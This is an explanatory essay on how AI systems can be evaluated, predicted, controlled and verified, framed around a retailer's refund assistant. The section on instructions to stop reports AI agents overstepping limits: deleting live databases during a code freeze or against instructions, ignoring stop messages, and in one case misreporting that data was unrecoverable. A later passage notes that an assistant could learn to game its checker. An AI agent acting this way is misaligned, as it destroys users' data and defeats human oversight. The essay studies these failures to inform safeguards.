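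Strong models were also harder to predict on new benchmarks. In the preprint of the ADeLe study (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers think one reason is that the collection has too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Current models are much stronger than o1, so predicting their failures would require harder questions.

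### Whether easy tasks are safe

Most people have no assessor and assume that a system that can do hard things will not fail at easy ones. Some of the ADeLe researchers had tested this assumption in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which studied 32 earlier models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and reformatting information. The researchers rated the difficulty of each item by how often people would expect an average person to fail.

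Models made more mistakes on items that people found harder, so human judgement of difficulty was a useful guide to where they would fail. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. Models with more training to follow instructions were less likely to decline to answer, but in many of the cases where they would otherwise have declined, they gave plausible wrong answers. People checking the outputs often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on easy items.

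That study predates reasoning models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, found that reasoning models also failed on some easy problems, including well-known puzzles that the researchers had changed to make them trivial. The models failed on some of these even when they could solve a problem with the same logic but a different description.

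The newest models do much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Four people answered the original question in each group and were right 90.8% of the time, so on questions like these the best models now make fewer mistakes than a typical person.

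Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on all four attempts. The top five models averaged 85.8%. If a model had a 3% chance of failing on each attempt, independently, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The failures are therefore concentrated in certain groups of questions, which makes them easier to predict. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception. A retailer using such a model might worry more about errors on customers' photographs of broken kettles than on their written messages.

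The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed on it, so these percentages overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general and can't be used to forecast errors in ordinary use. But they do show that a question being easy for a person is not enough reason to be certain that a model will answer it correctly.

### Testing the developer's predictions

If developers understood their models well, they should be able to predict what the models will do in tests they haven't run. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposes to check this. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, describes how a regulator might do so before it approves a model:

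1. The developer submits its own test results, and the regulator builds a new set of tests with a wider variety of inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run the new tests on the model.
3. The regulator gives them a detailed description of the new tests.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed.
5. The developer answers yes or no.
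6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model actually does.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, Chan suggests that the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring of the model in use, or block its release until the predictions improve.

Chan treats 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions as guesswork, but this is right only if the model succeeds on about half of the tests. A supplier that knew only the refund assistant's benchmark score could answer "yes" 1,000 times and be right about 980 times. The regulator could avoid this by using equal numbers of successes and failures, or by measuring how well the predictions distinguish between them. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. A developer that can't beat this group has not shown much understanding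 of its model.

Accurate predictions would be evidence that the developer knows how its test results carry over to other inputs, at least to inputs like those in the new tests. They would not be evidence that the model is safe, because a developer could correctly predict that its model will help with a cyberattack. Nor would they show how the model behaves when it can't detect a test, since it may detect the new tests too.

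Chan is unsure whether predicting test results is worth the effort. A developer that doubts its results could run a wider range of tests without predicting anything. It may also be that nobody can predict such results well, in which case there would be little point in examining developers one by one. If the regulator punishes developers more for underestimating a model's dangerous abilities than for overestimating them, developers may learn to overestimate every time.

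### A promise from fixed data

Of the methods that rely on a fixed dataset, conformal prediction comes closest to a promise about the next case. It gives a range or set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the right answer will be included with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose the assistant also estimates how much money a customer is owed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the standard procedure, which for the retailer would go as follows:

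1. Take 999 past requests that nobody used to build the assistant, and for which staff have worked out the right amount. These are the calibration cases.
2. Run the assistant on each and record its score, which here is the size of its error in dollars.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is \$4.
4. For each new request, report the assistant's estimate plus or minus \$4. An estimate of \$40 becomes "between \$36 and \$44".

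With $n$ calibration cases and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the rule is to take the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 1,000 × 0.9, or 900. With only eight calibration cases, $k$ would be 9. There would be no ninth score, so the method would return an infinitely wide range.

To prove this, we can rank the new request and the 999 others by the size of the assistant's error. If the new request is no different in kind from the rest, it is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 with the smallest errors, and whenever it is, the right amount lies within the range.

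The argument doesn't depend on how the assistant works or how large its errors tend to be, since a worse assistant gets a wider range. The only assumption is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning they would be just as likely to have arrived in any other order. Random draws from one source meet this condition. The guarantee can fail after a distribution shift, such as a change in requests caused by a courier strike, because cases from before and after the shift are not exchangeable.

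The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases the retailer might have drawn. With the 999 it has, the true figure will usually be between 88% and 92%.

### What the promise leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over all requests. A method can reach 90% by always being right for nine-tenths of customers and always wrong for the rest. If a tenth of the retailer's orders are from abroad and the assistant always forgets import duty, every foreign customer could get a range that misses the right amount, and the guarantee would still hold. Barber and colleagues give a medical example, in which a doctor's predictions could be 95% reliable across all patients but never correct for those under 25.

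A customer would rather have a 90% guarantee for her own request. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that this is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the distribution. In the version that Barber and colleagues give, suppose a method promises

$$\Pr\left(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for almost every input $x$ and every possible distribution, where $Y$ is the right answer and $C(x)$ the range the method reports. Then the average width of that range is infinite at almost every input, apart from inputs common enough to recur exactly. "Somewhere between minus infinity and infinity" is always correct and tells the customer nothing.

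The reason is that the data never include another case exactly like hers. Without assuming that similar requests have similar answers, we can't rule out that the right amount for her request is very different from the right amount for requests close to it. Customers' messages are made of a finite set of characters, so any message could recur, but most long messages never do, and the retailer faces much the same problem. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews later attempts to strengthen the guarantee, but the same basic limit still applies.

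Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee that holds for every group making up at least a tenth of requests. One crude way is to make the range miss the right amount for only 1% of all requests. Even if every miss falls in one such group, at most 10% of that group is affected. The retailer would then use the 990th smallest score instead of the 900th, which might make the range much wider. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

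If the retailer names the groups in advance, it can calibrate on each one separately and give customers who place foreign orders, for example, their own 90% guarantee. This requires enough calibration cases in each group, and it protects only the groups the retailer named.

Researchers have begun to apply conformal prediction to text. One common method splits a language model's answer into separate claims and deletes the least certain ones, using calibration cases to set the cutoff. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related method while the model is still reasoning. Over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases, the results stayed close to the guaranteed rate. Random splitting makes the cases exchangeable, as the method assumes, so the results confirm that the method works when this assumption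 holds, but not that it would work on new topics.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of how an average can hide differences between topics. The researchers calibrated the standard method on questions about inventions and landmarks together, and it met its target over the two topics combined but not within each one. A version that adjusts to the question came much closer to the target on both.

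## What would show that outputs can be controlled

Even a perfect forecast of the assistant's decisions would not let anyone change them. The sixth step of the retailer's argument is that people can control the outputs, which is a claim about what would happen under different instructions. Outputs are controllable if, for each output in a stated set, a user has some means of bringing it about from every stated starting point. If $X_0$ is the set of starting points, $U$ the set of things the user can do, $Y$ the set of targets and $f(x,u)$ the output, then

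$$\text{for every } x \in X_0 \text{ and every } y \in Y, \text{ there is some } u \in U \text{ such that } f(x,u) = y.$$

For the retailer's supervisor, a starting point is a customer's request and the conversation so far, the means are the instructions she can type, and the targets are "pay" and "refuse". Control also depends on who gives the instructions. If a fraudster can get a payout by wording a message the right way, the fraudster controls the assistant too.

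When outputs vary between runs, the definition of control needs a probability. *Taming AI Bots* (2023), an early attempt to define control for language models, points out that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with some probability above zero. Its definition therefore requires that, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost surely.

### Control and prediction

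Being able to predict a system's outputs does not show that anyone can control them. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can delay it. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every request is predictable, but its supervisor has no control over it.

Control is also possible without prediction. Suppose a program draws random numbers from 1 to 100 and a user wants a 37. She can't predict any draw, but she can discard draws until she gets one. This takes 100 draws on average, and she has a 99.3% chance of getting a 37 within 500. A supervisor could similarly rerun the assistant until it drafts a reply she likes. This works only if she can discard the other outputs before they have any effect, so it wouldn't help with an assistant whose payments go out immediately.

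### What instruction-following scores leave out

Some benchmarks give a model instructions and score whether it follows them. Each item combines one starting point, one target and one way of asking. A success shows that the model can reach that target from that starting point, but not that it would have produced a different output if instructed to.

Suppose the supervisor attaches an instruction to each of the 1,000 test requests, and 980 of them match what the assistant would have decided anyway. An assistant that ignored every instruction would score 98%. If she instead tried both instructions on every request, the same assistant would comply exactly half the time, and she could not get both decisions on any request.

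A test of control therefore has to vary the target while keeping the starting point the same. It also has to vary the starting point, because an instruction that works at the beginning of a conversation might fail after twenty angry messages. The means of control, including the wording and the number of attempts, have to vary too, because one failed instruction doesn't show that every instruction would fail. Results should be reported for each target and not only as an average, because an average can hide a target that nobody can reach.

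### Dialogue as a control process

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) built a test like this in *GenCtrl*, using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They treat a conversation as a control process that starts from some opening text. At each turn, the user adds an input, the model replies, and a fixed rule measures the reply, for example by counting its characters or scoring its formality from 0 to 1.

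The reachable set for one opening contains every measured value that some sequence of inputs can produce within a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) had already applied reachable sets to language models. It found that, for passages from Wikipedia, prompts of at most ten tokens could make a model produce the true next token over 97% of the time. That result concerns a single token, whereas *GenCtrl* measures whole replies over several turns.

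Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues draw inputs at random. They divide the scale into $N$ bins and aim to find every bin that a random input hits with probability at least $p$. The chance that $m$ independent conversations all miss one such bin is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, they need

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

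They also require $m$ to be at least $N$. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives 104 conversations. When they checked this on one model, about 40 were enough.

They then repeat the procedure from $k$ random openings and keep only the values that every opening reached. A value that fewer than 90% of openings can reach has less than a $0.9^k$ chance of being kept. With the settings they used, a choice between two outcomes takes about 60 openings and 170 conversations from each, or a little over 10,000 conversations in all. The retailer would need about that many to test whether its supervisor can get both "pay" and "refuse".

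### What the guarantee covers

Results of this kind are called probably approximately correct because they hold with high probability and within a stated tolerance. *GenCtrl* guarantees, with 95% confidence, that values reachable from too few openings make up only a small part of the estimated controllable set. The guarantee requires the measured values to be bounded but assumes nothing about how the model works.

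But Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for the tester's chosen way of drawing the openings, drawing the inputs and measuring the replies. In their text experiments, another language model wrote openings unrelated to the task, so the results would be weak evidence about whether outputs can be controlled when a customer is halfway through a complaint. A value also counts as reachable only if at least 5% of the random inputs lead to it. The test might therefore miss a value that only one unusual wording can reach, even though a user who knew that wording could reach it every time.

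### Results by task and model

The experiments in the main text used three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each conversation lasted five turns. After a wrong answer, the model received feedback such as "too formal" and the requested and actual values. The table gives the share of the requested range that was controllable when the first prompt included five worked examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
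|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | not all | all | all |
| An even or an odd number | not all | all | not all |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was fully controllable on formality and on even and odd numbers, but barely controllable on word length, where it often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Without the worked examples, no model was fully controllable on formality.

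SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate on even and odd numbers, but the task was not controllable. Average accuracy can be high despite a few bad openings, whereas the controllable set includes only values that the model reached from every sampled opening. If a model can produce an even number from 95% of openings and never from the rest, the chance that it can do so from all of 60 random openings is only about 5% ($0.95^{60}$). "Not all" in the table therefore doesn't mean that a model usually fails. Cheng and colleagues' claim that their estimate never leaves out a value that belongs in the set is true only of values that the model can reach from every opening.

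Feedback didn't always help. When asked for a formality of 96.31%, Qwen3-4B produced a sentence that scored 99.72%. It was told four times that its answer was too formal, but its later sentences all scored above 99.6%, and the last was the same as the second: "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once."

The image experiments show why it isn't enough for every value to be reachable. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, could produce pictures at every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. As with the random numbers, a user could get any level by generating pictures until one fitted, but asking for it made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues measure this separately, as calibration. FLUX-s did better when asked for between 0 and 20 objects, with a correlation above 0.9, but it typically missed by 3.5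 objects.

Among Qwen models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, control over formality increased with size, but the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The study left out frontier models, as The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile* notes, so these figures are a poor guide to what a retailer could expect from the best current ones. The method would work on frontier models too, since it needs only inputs and outputs.

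### What a model can produce and what a user can get

The definition of control requires only that some means exists. A user also has to find it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how often people can. Let $r$ be how much a user values an output, $r^*$ the value of the best output imaginable, $r^*_m$ the value of the best one the model can produce, and $r_h$ the value of the one the user actually gets. Then

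$$r^* - r_h = \underbrace{(r^* - r^*_m)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_m - r_h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

A user might value a perfect picture at 10, the best picture the model can make at 9, and the picture she ends up with at 5. The model's limits then account for 1 of the 5 lost points, and her difficulty in steering it accounts for the other 4. A benchmark that scores the quality of a model's pictures measures only the 1-point loss.

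The second gap is hard to measure because researchers rarely know what a user wants or whether the model can produce it. Vafa and colleagues solved both problems by having the model produce the target:

1. They gave an image model a random caption and kept the picture it made.
2. They showed this picture, but not the caption, to a person, who had five attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts for the same model.
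3. Other people judged how close the attempts came.

The study used ten image models, 277 participants and 554 pictures. The judges rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and would have been very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the problem was that the models didn't follow the descriptions. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it.

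Much of the improvement also seems to have come from luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. The best of these rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of attempts as the participants, and 87% with 20 attempts.

A smaller experiment with five language models had similar results. Participants tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline to match a target, without using the target's new words in their prompts. Judges were very satisfied with about 17% of the rewritten headlines, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time.

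Matching one exact picture is a stricter test than most users need, and banning certain words removed the easiest way to control the text. But the models had produced every target, so an inability to produce them can't explain the failures.

How controllable a model is depends partly on its interface. In another experiment, participants using an older image model could choose between variations of a picture instead of rewriting their prompt. After the researchers trained the system to suggest more useful variations, the average improvement more than doubled, and the last picture beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% when participants rewrote prompts. The retailer's supervisor may likewise get more control from a button marked "refuse" than from any instruction she could type.

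Steering is also easier when a model can produce fewer outputs. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable. A measure of control is therefore informative only when reported with the targets it covers.

### Instructions to stop

Control can also mean keeping a system within limits or being able to stop it. One success is enough to show that a target is reachable, but a limit has to hold at every step. As with a claim about every input, a sample can show that the limit fails but can't prove that it always holds.

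In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose users can create software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes were allowed. According to SaaStr, the business community he founded, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it himself.

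A score on programming tasks would have revealed little about this risk, because it measures whether the agent completes the work it is given. Throughout a freeze, the agent should change nothing. An evaluator could test this by giving the agent a problem it can fix, forbidding it to act, and then checking whether the database has changed.

Even then, the result depends on which starting points were tested. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction seems to have been lost when the agent condensed the emails to fit its working memory. It began deleting them and kept going despite her messages to stop, so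 she had to run to her computer to stop it. SmarterArticles also cites an October 2026 study in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict how often other agents will do the same.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

One reply is that the retailer doesn't need to predict or steer the assistant's outputs if it limits what they can do. Suppose its payment system rejects any refund that is larger than the price paid or would take the day's total above \$80,000. The assistant then can't pay out more than \$80,000 in a day, whatever a fraudster writes and however the model responds. These rules only compare numbers, so programmers can check them far more thoroughly than they could check a language model.

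Replit took this approach after the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate the databases used for development from those that hold live data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin warned users to be completely sure what data an agent can access, because they can't trust the agent itself.

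This is a good argument, and for serious harms it is usually a better basis for confidence than a test score. But the retailer now needs evidence about the limits instead of the model's behaviour. It has to show that the limits cover every way the assistant could do damage, that they work, and that anything they still allow is acceptable. If honest customers are owed \$60,000 on a typical day, the cap still allows \$20,000 of fraud. The cap also doesn't stop the assistant from refusing people who deserve a refund.

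Missing a route can be disastrous. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes, and had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the agent could use an access token whose broad permissions gave it a route out of staging. The hosting service also let a single command erase the data without confirmation, along with the backups, which were stored in the same place.

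Replit's limit leaves a smaller gap. The company's documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds an app's live data, and can only read a copy of it. But if the agent deletes a column or table from the development database, publishing the app applies that change to the production database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. The safety of the live data then depends on the user reading the warning before approving the change.

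## Verified outputs and guaranteed outcomes

The retailer's argument ends with a promise to customers about outcomes. That promise could mean four things, each involving a specification, a precise statement of the property an output must have. The retailer's specification might be that the assistant never refunds more than the customer paid and never refunds goods delivered more than 30 days ago. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean that decision $y$ on request $x$ meets the specification. Let $f(x)$ be the assistant's decision, $X$ a set of requests, and $W$ the set of circumstances in which a decision might take effect.

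| Claim | In symbols | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|---|
| This decision meets the specification. | $\varphi(x_0,y_0)$ | a specification and one check |
| Every decision the retailer releases meets it. | for every released pair $(x,y)$, $\varphi(x,y)$ | a check on every decision, and something safe to do when a check fails |
| The assistant meets it on every request in a set. | for every $x \in X$, $\varphi(x,f(x))$ | reasoning about how the assistant works, unless the set is small enough to test in full |
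| The result in the world is what the retailer intends. | for every $x \in X$ and $w \in W$, the result of $f(x)$ in $w$ is as intended | a specification that captures the intention, and true assumptions about the world |

If the assistant's decisions vary between runs, the claim about every request must either cover every decision it could make or hold with a stated probability. The claim about results also depends on things outside the assistant. A \$40 refund for a \$40 kettle delivered last week meets the specification even if the customer dropped the kettle himself.

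### One verified output

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and straight edges, like a cube or a pyramid, in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges that is always enough to get from one corner to any other. A cube has six sides, which mathematicians call facets, and a diameter of 3. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes $\Delta(d,n)$ for the largest diameter of any $d$-dimensional polytope with $n$ facets. The conjecture was that some polynomial $p$ satisfies

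$$\Delta(d,n) \le p(d,n) \quad \text{for all } d \text{ and } n.$$

The disproof constructs polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* gives the dimension of the smallest one as $10^{10^{19}}$, a figure Huiberts got from an AI model. Nobody could find a counterexample of that size by measuring polytopes one at a time.

Huiberts, who works on optimisation, had not looked at the proof when she wrote about it. She believed the result because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows logically from earlier steps. This is a good reason to believe it, because the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer "89 and 97" by multiplying the two numbers, even if the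 answer came from a stranger.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people meant, as Spencer points out about another AI proof in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem*. Lean all but rules out an error in the reasoning, which leaves the details of the statement to check. This is fairly easy for a famous conjecture, because it fits in a sentence and many experts know exactly how it should be stated.

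The Lean check establishes that the conjecture is false, but it shows nothing about the next answer the same AI gives. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists well over a hundred papers by an unreleased OpenAI model. As of 7 October, not all of them had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the others "could have issues". The verified proofs are evidence that the model is good at mathematics, but using them to judge an unchecked proof is the same kind of inference as using a test score to predict how a system will handle a new input.

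### Checking every output before release

The retailer can make a claim about all released decisions by checking each one before release. The system releases a decision if it passes the check, and otherwise withholds it and sends the request to staff. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only decisions that meet the specification, then every released decision meets it, however bad the assistant is.

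But this doesn't ensure that the system releases anything. If the assistant got every decision wrong, the checker would reject them all and staff would do all the work. The retailer therefore has to report how many decisions the system releases and how many of those are right.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs a system must withhold. The 2026 paper allows any kind of loss, but the argument is simplest for outputs that are either right or wrong. Let $\mu$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong, $\alpha$ the share of wrong outputs the retailer will accept among those it releases, and $p$ the share it releases. Wrong outputs among the released ones make up at most $\alpha p$ of the total, and even if every withheld output is wrong, those add only $1-p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which gives

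$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If the assistant is wrong on 2% of requests and the retailer wants at most 0.1% of released decisions to be wrong, the retailer must withhold at least 1.9% of decisions, or about 950 a month. That would be enough only if the checker withheld no correct decisions, and a real checker would withhold many.

### When the checker makes mistakes

For most of what the retailer cares about, such as whether the assistant has understood a customer's complaint, no sound checker exists. It might use a second language model instead. Suppose this checker accepts 99% of right decisions and 1% of wrong ones. If the assistant is right with probability $g$, the share of accepted decisions that are wrong is

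$$\frac{0.01\,(1-g)}{0.99\,g + 0.01\,(1-g)}.$$

| Assistant right | Decisions released | Wrong among those released | Wrong decisions released a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97% | 0.02% | 10 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.11% | 50 |
| 30% | 30% | 2.3% | 350 |
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 495 |

The checker is the same in every row, but how much assurance it provides depends heavily on the assistant. A retailer that knew only that its checker was "99% accurate" could not tell whether one in 5,000 released decisions was wrong or half of them were.

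Retries make it more likely that a wrong decision will be accepted. Suppose the system asks the assistant to try again whenever the checker rejects a decision. On a request that the assistant always gets wrong, each attempt has a 1% chance of being accepted. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts a wrong decision within 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The chance could be even higher if the assistant was trained to satisfy the checker, because it could learn which wrong decisions the checker accepts.

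The 1% is itself a score on a fixed dataset. Somebody collected wrong decisions and counted how many the checker accepted. If the retailer replaces the assistant's model, the new one may make mistakes of a kind that the dataset doesn't include.

### Proving a property for every input

Checking outputs one at a time never shows that the assistant will get the next one right. For that, people have to reason about the system itself, as Dijkstra recommended for ordinary programs. Neural network verification does this for trained networks. A tiny network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is enough to illustrate how it works:

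$$h_1 = \max(0,\,a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,b-a), \qquad y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose we want to prove that the output $y$ is positive whenever $a$ and $b$ are between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such pairs, so no test can cover them all. Interval arithmetic works with ranges instead of single numbers:

1. The difference $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1, and so does $b-a$.
2. So $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1.
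3. So $y$ lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5.

This is correct but doesn't settle the question, because the range includes negative numbers. The range is too wide because the calculation allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to equal 1 at the same time, although one of them is always 0. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $a \ge b$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y$ is at least 0.5. If $a < b$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y$ is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every pair, so the property is proved.

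Verifiers automate this combination of rough ranges and splitting, which computer scientists call branch and bound. Each $\max$ in the network can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion cases. Tighter ranges reduce the need to split. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes one improvement, the zonotope, which tracks how different values depend on the same inputs. Intervals give a range of −2 to 2 for $(a-b)+(b-a)$, while a zonotope gives exactly 0 because it records that the terms cancel.

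*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verification is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify a false property but sometimes fail to prove a true one.

### How large a network people can verify

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

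| Networks | Task | Parameters per network | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 |
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| ViT | classify images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | classify images | 138 million | 18 |

The largest network had 138 million parameters, the same as in the previous year's competition. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were much smaller still, and their developers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most defences for language models have no provable guarantee. It predicts that people will eventually be able to verify individual properties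 of models with billions of parameters.

Many of the proofs also cover only small sets of inputs. A typical proof shows that an image classifier keeps giving the right label when every colour value in one picture changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. One network in the competition, trained specially to make such proofs easier, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under every such change for only 66.0%. Each proof covers infinitely many versions of one test picture, but the 66.0% is an ordinary benchmark score. A proof for a new picture would require running the verifier again.

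A proof can cover a more useful set of inputs when each input consists of only a few numbers. The aircraft networks take five numbers, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a property can cover whole ranges of encounters. Refund requests can't be described so simply. In the safeNLP problems, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier proves that a small classifier gives the right answer throughout a box containing a sentence and several paraphrases of it. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, so a new paraphrase could produce numbers outside the box.

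Verifiers are software too, and can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. The winner had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Some of these were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. One set of problems hides counterexamples where the usual searches miss them, to catch tools that report false proofs. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check, as Lean does for mathematics.

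The network in the proof also differs from the one that runs on the computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, and rounding can change an answer that is very close to a boundary. The organisers now fix the software version and the amount of error they tolerate, which makes their verdicts repeatable. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still come out differently on another system.

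### Bounds for a single prompt

Researchers can make rigorous claims about how large language models behave on very small sets of inputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Earlier researchers had estimated this probability, called the prompt's elicitation probability, by sampling.

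The model's possible answers form a tree in which each token is a choice of branch, and the model assigns a probability to each choice. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. A separate rule, which could be a list of forbidden words, another model or a human moderator, determines which answers are harmful. Once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too.

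The full tree is far too large to explore, but any part of it gives a lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer. If a search finds a harmful beginning whose tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02, that chance is at least 0.002, whatever the rest of the tree contains. To find such branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues look for internal activity that resembles the activity behind known harmful answers. This search might miss many harmful branches, but the limit would still be correct because it includes only the branches found.

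In one experiment, researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt asking for the ingredients of an explosive. Using a search that generated 1,000 tokens, they proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so its lower limit on that chance was zero.

The certain result is therefore that the model can give a harmful answer. To call the model safe, a developer would need an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer, and that limit comes from ordinary sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval. In the same experiment, the limit was 5.2% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to about 70 sampled answers, none of them harmful. Another 7,000 harmless answers would lower it to about 0.05%, but it would still hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

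A guaranteed upper limit on the chance of a behaviour is possible in principle. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) obtains one by assuming that every unexplored branch leads to the behaviour. If a search covers 90% of the total probability and finds that 0.2% of the total leads to the behaviour, the true chance is between 0.2% and 10.2%. Long answers make this difficult. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at every step, the most likely 100-token answer has a chance of only about 1 in 38,000 ($0.9^{100}$), so a search that follows a few thousand answers could leave most of the probability unexplored.

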